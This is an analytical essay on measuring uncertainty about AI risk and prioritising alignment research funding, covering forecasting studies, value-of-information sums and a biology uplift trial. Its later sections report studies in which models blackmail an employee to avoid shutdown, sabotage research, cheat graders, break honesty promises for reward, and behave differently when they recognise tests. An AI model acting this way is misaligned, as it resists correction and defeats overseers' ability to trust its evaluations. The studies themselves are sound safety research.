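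The superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, mostly needed to see AI do concrete harm before they would change their minds. The experts, who put it at about 17 percent, cared more about whether anyone had solved alignment. They would take it as bad news if no aligned system existed by 2070. The superforecasters slightly lowered their estimates on that assumption, perhaps because they took it to mean that nobody had built such a capable system at all. The same event can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how a forecaster explains it.

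The experts also found questions about 2050 to 2070 much more informative than those about 2030 (5.9 percent versus 0.63 percent on average). This is one of the study's few statistically significant differences (p = .043). It is discouraging for early assessment because, if the experts are right, Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, and the most useful answers will arrive when AI is much harder to change.

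### How far to trust the scores

The average interview question for 2030 would resolve about 1.2 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction, and the average popular question a little over 0.1 percent. The interview question is nine times as informative, but both numbers are small. Even someone who knew the answers to all the 2030 questions would still have most of their uncertainty about extinction.

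Single respondents also had a large effect. One superforecaster gave the question about people being shut out of banking or voting a score of 25 percent. This person saw only a 0.5 percent chance of the event happening, but would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it did. Half of the extinction risk they saw therefore lay in futures where the event occurred. Without this one answer, the question's average would drop from 3.6 to about 0.5 percent, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to roughly sixfold. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction. That is reasonable, but it makes the order of the questions very uncertain, and no two questions differed significantly in either group.

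Filtering probably explains some of the advantage. In an earlier round, the same superforecasters had picked out most of the interview questions as informative, while the researchers chose the rival questions for popularity. As a check, the researchers also included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the list. These scored 0.02 and 0.26 percent, about the same as the popular questions. So a good way to find informative questions may be to collect many from any source and screen them, and to use interviews to add topics that the public missed. Questions about alignment, for example, made up 20 percent of the interview set and 12 percent of the public one.

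People also find conditional forecasts hard. Many of the superforecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, rating the crux and extinction together as more likely than extinction alone. Some of their basic estimates also changed over time. When seven of the eight took part in another survey some months later, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the risk, which raised the group's average to 0.94 percent.

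That later survey included combinations of four high-scoring questions, because cruxes overlap and their scores can't be added together. The superforecasters' estimate would be almost eleven times higher if all four events happened, and would fall to about a third of its value if none did. An assessor who funds research on two closely related cruxes may be paying twice for much the same information.

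Measurement is also harder when an event affects the risk as well as revealing it. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot", given that a frightening accident might make governments act. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this warning shot involved people losing access to services and rights, which might not provoke much of a reaction. In a separate project, worried participants said they would lower their estimates after a series of deadly accidents. If an accident shows that AI is dangerous but also leads to better safeguards, the two effects can cancel out in the estimate, and the question gets a low score even though the accident would matter a great deal.

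### Why sceptics and worriers stay apart

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven worried specialists spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments.

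The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was a poor one, since each side could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much either. The researchers tested this with a second measure, the value of discrimination, which is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer to a question. It differs from information value because an event that doubled both people's estimates would be informative to each of them but would leave them further apart. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected a top crux to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20.

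The disagreement had more to do with the long run. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the worried group gave 88 percent. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried group. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

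The fourth explanation was that the two groups see the world differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. No experiment planned for 2030 will show which starting point is better.

The two sides had mostly different cruxes. The worried group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. This matters for research funding, because a successful alignment project could reassure the worried group without changing the sceptics' views. Tests for dangerous abilities were the main exception, because both sides said the results would change their views. Near-term economic effects and progress in many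 AI abilities were weak cruxes, although both are popular subjects of debate.

The participants may have been unusually hard to persuade, since the organisers had recruited them for holding opposite views. But people in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed 13 adversarial collaborations. Asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a fuller account of the survey. The survey did not include scholars whose projects had collapsed, so the true rate may be lower.

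### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Past accuracy is only a partial guide to which group of forecasters to trust. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and found them about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had been too cautious. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to advances that then happened, and the specialists 24.6 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*. This favours the specialists on the speed of AI progress, but they could still be wrong about its danger.

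The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in its eighth round the panel answered a question from the summer of 2025 for a second time. Repeating questions shows how much people change their minds, whereas information value depends on how much they expect to. McCaslin and colleagues proposed testing this directly by asking the same participants again after 2030 and checking whether those who said a certain event would triple their estimate have in fact tripled it.

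The amount of work required is another obstacle. The conditional trees project needed over 20 long interviews, a team of question writers and several rounds of surveys, and the experts were much less keen on rating questions than on inventing them. McCaslin and colleagues suggested using language models for some of the work. Professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on the leaderboard cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, so it is probably safer to have models draft and sort the questions than supply the probabilities.

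### From information to decisions

The highest-scoring question among the superforecasters was whether AI would kill more than a million people. No research project can answer that question ahead of time, and by the time events settle it, it is too late for a warning. A funder needs to know a study's decision value, which is how much the study would improve a choice that somebody still has to make. EA Forum's *Value of information* defines this by how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

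To calculate it, compare the best choice available now with the best choice after each possible result. In an MIT lecture, Richard de Neufville does this with a decision tree, working out the best decision for every result the test could give:

Decision value = Σ P(result) × (value of the best choice after that result) − (value of the best choice now)

The symbol Σ means adding up over all the possible results.

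Suppose a developer has trained an AI system to behave well in familiar situations and estimates a 0.6 probability that the training carries over to new ones. The developer can rely on the training, which is worth 10 if it carries over and 0 if it doesn't, in whatever units the developer uses to compare outcomes. Or it can run a broader safety programme, with further training and monitoring, which is worth 5 either way.

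Relying on the training has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so without further information the developer should rely on it. With perfect knowledge, the developer would rely on the training when it carries over and choose the broader programme when it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Perfect knowledge is worth the difference, 8 − 6 = 2, so no study of the question can be worth more than 2 to the developer.

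Real studies can be wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. The probability that it finds that the training carries over is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. After that finding, the probability that the training does carry over is 0.48/0.56, or about 86 percent, and relying on it is worth 8.6. After the opposite finding, the probability is only 27 percent and relying on the training is worth 2.7, so the developer should switch to the broader programme, which is worth 5. The expected value with the study is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 5 = 7, compared with 6 without it, so the study is worth 1.

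A study that is right only 55 percent of the time has no decision value. If it reports that the training does not carry over, the probability that the training carries over falls from 60 to 55 percent. Relying is still worth 5.5, so the developer does what it would have done without the study. In this example, a study has to be right more than 60 percent of the time to have any decision value.

| How often the study is right | Share of uncertainty resolved | Decision value |
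|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 2 |
| 80% of the time | 28% | 1 |
| 55% of the time | 0.7% | 0 |

The weak study's information value is 0.7 percent of the maximum, which is higher than the superforecasters' average score for every popular question in the conditional trees project, though that project had a different final outcome. Even perfect information can be worthless for a decision. If relying on the training had a value of 6 when the training failed to carry over, relying on it would be the better choice in both cases, and the developer would have no practical reason to find out whether it carries over. The developer also has no practical reason to find out if the results arrive after the system has been released and can't be withdrawn.

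If a failure would be a disaster, relying on training that doesn't carry over might have a value of −100 instead of 0. Without a study, the developer would then choose the broader programme, so a study is useful only if it could justify dropping that programme. A study that is right 80 percent of the time can't, because even after a favourable report there is a 14 percent chance of disaster, and relying on the training has an expected value of about −6. Perfect knowledge is now worth 3, more than before, but a study has to be right over 93 percent of the time to be worth anything. When the possible harm is very large, a few excellent studies can therefore be worth more than many decent ones, unless the decent ones make different mistakes and someone can combine them.

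Decision value depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, a weakness that information value avoids. A developer that scores the failure at 0 would pay for the 80 percent study, and a regulator that scores it at −100 would not, although they agree on every probability. This kind of disagreement is ambiguity, and an assessor can deal with it by showing the calculation for several sets of payoffs. If a study is worth its cost under all of them, a funder can support it without settling the disagreement.

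Information value helps an assessor search widely when nobody yet knows which decisions will come up, as is often the case with a new technology. Decision value is the better guide once somebody has a particular choice to make.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers have run a proper experiment on one contested question about AI, whether it would help novices develop biological weapons. This risk led companies to add extra safeguards in 2025. The leading models did very well on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether that would help an untrained person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far to find out.

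The study randomly assigned 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and all with very little laboratory experience, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without teachers on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

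Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they gave up or ran out of time.

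Specialists and superforecasters had expected more people to complete the core tasks, predicting 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group. The researchers had planned for even higher rates when they chose the sample size. Because so few succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The forecasters had expected AI to make success a little over twice as likely, and the trial did not rule that out, since the model's range for the core tasks went up to 2.35.

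The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence on whether they gave a modest boost. Its value depends on the decision. A company should not have removed its safeguards because of this result, for the same reason that the 80 percent study was useless when a failure meant a loss of 100. The trial was much more useful to someone deciding how far to trust written tests of biological knowledge, because the models had done well on those tests but their users had not done well in the laboratory. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, represents AI companies, which might welcome a reassuring result. But Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the funders had no authority over the design.

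The trial's result was becoming outdated before it was published. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, which participants received on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the end. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon several times as long as GPT-5's. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. For instance, about 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, which users could learn to do, and models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences, which better models would do less often.

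Other findings may hold for longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. A model that knows more biology would still have that disadvantage, although an AI system that could watch the user's hands and correct them might not.

Repeating the trial for every new generation of models would be expensive, since the participants spent over 20,000 hours in the laboratory. A smaller trial could still be informative if it measured progress through the tasks instead of completion. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. Counting steps uses data from every participant who started a task, whereas the main result depended on the nine people who finished.

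## Which research fields in alignment follow from the uncertainties?

The biology trial answered part of one question. Governments and foundations that pay for AI research have to choose between whole fields, and nobody can calculate a decision value for every study that a field might produce. They can make a rougher comparison using four criteria:

- Importance is how much the outcome depends on the answer, and whether anyone would act differently after learning it.
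- Tractability is how likely the work is to produce an answer.
- Neglect is how much of the necessary work other people will leave undone.
- Lead time is how long the research takes, compared with how soon somebody needs the result.

An area that does well on these criteria is a priority research field. Funders support it ahead of others because its results would resolve or reduce an important uncertainty.

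### How lead time can reverse a ranking

Suppose a funder has to choose between better safety tests and a theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. In the invented scores below, importance is rated out of 10, tractability is the chance of success, and neglect is the chance that nobody else would do the work.

| | Better tests | Theory of training |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 8 | 10 |
| Tractability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
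| Neglect | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Score without lead time | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Lead time | 2 years | 6 years |
| Chance that the result comes in time | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Score with lead time | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The theory loses its lead once the funder considers time, because it would take six years and the funder sees only a 40 percent chance that the decision the theory is meant to inform will still be open by then.

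A long lead time can also be a reason to start sooner. Suppose the decision is certain to come in eight years, and the funder has money for one field now and for the other in three years. If the funder starts with the tests, the theory will be finished in nine years, a year too late, but if it starts with the theory, both will be ready in time. It should therefore start with the theory, even if the tests have the higher score.

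### How experts have set priorities

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They came from universities, governments, civil society and AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A committee of eight scientists had prepared a draft from the first International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas. Participants commented on it over several rounds, and the result was the *Singapore Consensus* (2025). It covers technical research on general-purpose AI, leaves out policy research, and sorts its topics into three areas:

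- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without anyone stealing it.
- Development covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- Control starts once a system exists. It includes monitoring the system and stepping in when needed, tracking AI across the economy, and helping society adapt.

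The *Singapore Consensus* groups topics into three areas by the kind of work involved but does not rank them by importance. This probably made agreement easier, since nobody had to accept that their own field mattered less. The document is therefore more useful for checking a research programme for gaps than for deciding what to fund first. It does help with that decision by identifying work that competitors would gain from sharing, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Such work may be more tractable than it looks, because rival companies have a reason to help.

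AI2050, a $125 million programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asks people to imagine that AI has turned out hugely beneficial by 2050 and to name the problems that someone must have solved to get there. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the programme's list of ten, which includes alignment alongside economic disruption, geopolitics and broad participation. The method finds problems that a narrower group might miss, but it doesn't show which of them need answers by 2028.

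Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields on how much further work in them would help prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence. Critch also scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and predicted how neglected it would be in 2030. Neglect here means less technical progress than is needed, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. Critch did not score tractability and called the ratings entirely subjective.

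| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of AI and its developers | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
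| Agent foundations (the theory of ideal decision makers) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with several AI systems | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning (inferring what a user wants) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a crude ranking, though Critch did not do this. With the 2020 figures, interpretability scores 48 and agent foundations 24. With the 2030 figures, interpretability scores 16 and agent foundations 21. Someone choosing a ten-year project in 2020 should have used the 2030 figures, because Critch expected other people to do most of the interpretability work in the meantime.

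Critch also gave a political reason to start research early. When a government demands that AI be fair or safe, companies can more easily dismiss the demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away than if it is one year away.

The low score for robustness was controversial. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research would mostly bring the release date forward without making the released system safer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, so anything that makes reliability easier to achieve should also make the released systems more reliable. Christiano also defended alignment research more generally, arguing that if developers can better control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently do things that nobody wants.

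Critch argued more broadly that aligning one AI system with one user isn't enough, because much of the danger comes from many systems and many people interacting. This is why accountability and social choice rank so high on his list. The scores depend heavily on his view of where the danger lies, and someone with Christiano's view would order the fields differently. As a reader pointed out, a low score can mean either that a field does little or that it does a lot of both good and harm.

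### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

One of the most uncertain links in the causal chain from training to harm is what a system learns from its training. Researchers at Anthropic have studied part of this by giving models fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model that handles a company's email finds out that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, blackmailed him.

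*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of training data are in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
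| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 3 million | 19% |

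In the second row, every training example showed an AI resisting a temptation much like those in the tests, but this had little effect. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more. In the most efficient training, the model gave advice instead of facing a dilemma itself. For example, a user asked about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the model explained what would be right. This training matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated check of its behaviour.

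Training on near copies of a test can make the score misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the controlled experiments.

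Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. But that stage used tasks meant to teach harmless behaviour, so it was a fairly weak test of whether the improvement would last. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

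OpenAI also has evidence of good behaviour spreading. Its researchers added to the training a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and concern for people's well-being, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also reduced cheating and deception outside health. Each company chose its own tests, and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

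Bad behaviour can also spread from one task to others, but how far it spreads varies a great deal, as two experiments described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* show. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it became immoral in general, giving dangerous medical advice and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. Their "Hacker Opus" cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer and made the grader clearly visible.

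Training carries over to new situations, but researchers can't yet predict how far. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations, and they don't know whether their methods will work on much more capable models. The priority field is the study of generalisation, which would let developers predict from the training data how a model will behave in situations the data don't cover. In a good study, researchers would publish their prediction before the training starts, and researchers at another company would repeat the work. This would cost far less than training a new model from scratch, since most of these experiments added a little training to an existing model.

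### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

Qi and colleagues made Hacker Opus with deliberately bad training. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, might have a milder version of the same effect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model whose goal is to do what they intend will behave the same as a model whose only goal is a high score.

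*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The method changes what a model believes about its grader and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes too. The paper comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

For one experiment, researchers had a language model write thousands of memos, articles and other documents from a fictional world where OpenAI's grader prefers code with single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style that the grader prefers in the documents that copy was trained on, the model is "reward-seeking".

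The authorities' preferences had to oppose each other because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted often assumed that the others wanted the same. Following the grader could then have been an attempt to please the user. The researchers also tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues blame weak training of that model, which is plausible but leaves some doubt about the method.

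They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, while conflicts between the other authorities changed the results much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

The most worrying result came from a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

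| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The comparison is clearer in odds, the chance of breaking the promise divided by the chance of keeping it. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty made the odds about twice as high for the early version (0.67 compared with 0.32) and about 68 times as high for the late version (6.7 compared with 0.1). The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any of the documents, so the belief that honesty earned a reward made it honest.

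This is strong evidence about one training run, but o3 dates from 2025, and the versions studied were not the product OpenAI released. Nobody knows how much safety training would reduce the effect. Højmark and colleagues think safety training might teach a model what graders reward in particular situations without changing the underlying habit.

Other researchers are trying to explain why such habits spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics, treating behaviours like genes that become more or less common. Under a widely used form of reinforcement learning, each batch of training strengthens a behaviour by

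Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in 10 percent of attempts with an advantage of 0.5 gains 0.05 × κη, while one that appears in 1 percent with an advantage of 2 gains 0.02 × κη. The more common behaviour therefore grows faster at first, even though it is less useful. A developer can estimate π and Ā before reinforcement learning begins and so predict which bad behaviours will grow, but only if someone has thought to look for them.

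A habit can spread even if the grader doesn't reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany good actions still became more common, and one that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. If thinking about the grader tends to accompany good answers, it could spread in the same way.

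More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one kind of programming task earns rewards only on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps on every task. In the mathematical model *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. This seems to conflict with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues that more varied training made good behaviour carry over better. The two results are compatible if the effect of variety depends on whether the graders reward what the developers intend. An experiment could test this by varying the number of tasks and the share of faulty graders separately.

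This points to the study of how traits spread during training, a field that has started to attract support. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Seven months earlier, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that this kind of work had replaced testing as Apollo's first priority, because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. Apollo wants to understand the next models before developers train them.

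### Can testers trust a test that the model recognises?

Research on generalisation and on reward-seeking depends on tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Højmark and colleagues give examples from tests that set the grader's wishes against the users'. One model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also recognised the test and wrote its code in the users' style. A tester who looked only at the results would have concluded that both models put users first. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

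In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in writing in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, a model acted on the grader without saying so, and someone who relied on its written reasoning would have missed it. Anthropic instead monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the instructions nor the model's own words mentioned grading.

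A simple calculation shows why this matters. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then

measured misbehaviour = real misbehaviour × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose testers see a behaviour in 2 percent of tests, and the model never shows it in tests it recognises. If the model recognises none of the tests, the real rate is also 2 percent. If it recognises half of them, the real rate is 4 percent, and if it recognises 90 percent of them, the real rate is 20 percent.

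Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Hacker Opus behaved worse when it could see a grader, so a test with an obvious grader would have exaggerated how dangerous it was in ordinary use. Testers can't simply raise their estimates of danger to correct for recognition, because they may not know whether the test overstated or understated the danger.

The priority field here is evaluation that still works when models recognise tests. Researchers could estimate how often a model recognises tests, make tests harder to tell from real use, or read the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues offer another approach. Their models had learned the grader's preferences from documents before the test, so the test didn't have to mention them. They searched the transcripts for signs that a model doubted its new beliefs and found no clear case.

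Research on testing probably has the strongest claim to early funding of the three fields. Research on generalisation needs a trustworthy way to check whether good behaviour has carried over, and research on training needs one to check whether a bad habit has spread. Better ways of testing could also be used on future models, though Apollo is right that tests of current models can't reveal what those models will do.

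### Should funders avoid doubtful assumptions?

Funders also have to decide how much risk to take on any one research programme. Researchers assessing a method for aligning very advanced AI can reject one that would have worked, which delays the benefits, or trust one that fails, which could be catastrophic. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that the second mistake is so much worse that researchers should accept more of the first to avoid it.

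One way to do this is to rely on fewer assumptions, since each added assumption lowers the chance that all of them hold. Some assumptions can't be avoided or tested, and Worley asks which of these would do the least damage if wrong.

Worley's main example is whether moral facts exist, meaning truths about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's opinion. An AI system has to settle conflicts between people's values, and its developers could build it to do this by finding and applying moral facts. Suppose there are none, but the system decides that the Golden Rule is one. Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie. Both could have what they want, but the system reasons that Alice should not eat cake because she wants others not to eat it. It applies the same reasoning to Bob and pie, so neither gets what they want.

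It is safer for developers to assume that there are no moral facts, because if they are wrong, the system can still learn much of the truth from people's values, which the facts will have influenced. Worley thinks it is safest to leave the question open, so that the system can change its view as it learns more.

The argument is convincing when a developer is deciding whether to rely on a method, because the developer would have to be very sure that the method works, as in the earlier example with a possible loss of 100. The argument is much weaker when the decision is whether to fund research. A programme that fails in the laboratory takes money and time, and becomes dangerous only if someone trusts its results without checking them properly. Worley also assumes that rejecting a good method merely causes a delay. But if competitors go ahead anyway, the world may get advanced AI without the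 method that would have made it safe.

The argument for a broad portfolio is that nobody knows which approach will work. In the discussion of Critch's ratings, the commenter Sammy Martin asked why anyone should put all their hopes on one plan when another was relatively neglected. If three independent programmes each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66 percent.

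The programmes need to depend on different assumptions, though. Suppose all three depend on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each has a 60 percent chance of working if it is. Each programme still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47 percent, and funding more programmes of this kind could never raise it above 50 percent. Worley's concern about assumptions is therefore useful to people who want a broad portfolio. They should list what each programme assumes and spread their money across different assumptions. For instance, a project that relies on a model's written reasoning and one that relies on its internal activity are less likely to fail together than two projects that both trust what the model writes.

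### One word for competing aims

All of these rankings rest on the assumption that people agree on what alignment is for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers use the word for at least three aims, which differ in what to align and what to align it with.

| Aim | What researchers want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | The behaviour of a system on tasks they can measure | What its developers intend |
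| Social judiciousness | AI as people actually use it in society | An outside standard, such as fairness |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals that very advanced AI pursues | Goals that do not lead it to take control |

These aims can conflict. Language models sometimes make things up, which researchers call hallucination. Reducing hallucination serves the first two aims, because it makes a system more reliable and limits the spread of false information. Someone concerned about takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of its situation could also be better at deceiving the people who supervise it. Jha and colleagues trace the conflict to disagreement over whether harm comes mainly from AI that is bad at its task or from AI that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal.

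The conflict may matter less for funding hallucination research than it seems. Customers dislike made-up answers, so companies will work on the problem whatever safety funders do. A funder who favors neglected fields would therefore give it a low priority under any of the three aims. The conflict matters more for fields that companies have little reason to fund, such as research on how chatbots affect public debate or whether a future system might hide its goals.

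A single ranking conceals this disagreement because it has to weight each aim, even if no one states the weights. Critch's low score for robustness would make little sense to someone who cares most about task reliability. An assessor can instead rank the fields separately under each aim and show funders where the lists agree, much as multicriteria mapping does for policy options. As a related precaution, Jha and colleagues recommend distinguishing the broad aim from the proxy that an experiment measures. The blackmail rate, for example, is a proxy for how a model would behave if it had a real chance to resist its developers, and a low rate is weak evidence that the model is fair or accurate.

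Evaluation methods that still work when models recognise tests would rank fairly high on all three lists. A company wants its product to work for customers as it did in testing. A regulator concerned about discrimination needs to know that a model is as fair in use as it was in an audit. People who fear a takeover worry most about a system that behaves well only while someone is checking.

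## Which early signs would show how an uncertainty is being settled?

Research on testing and generalisation will take years, and governments and companies have to make decisions about AI in the meantime. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, on weak evidence, its measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may have no time to prepare, because a new model can have a dangerous ability that the last one lacked.

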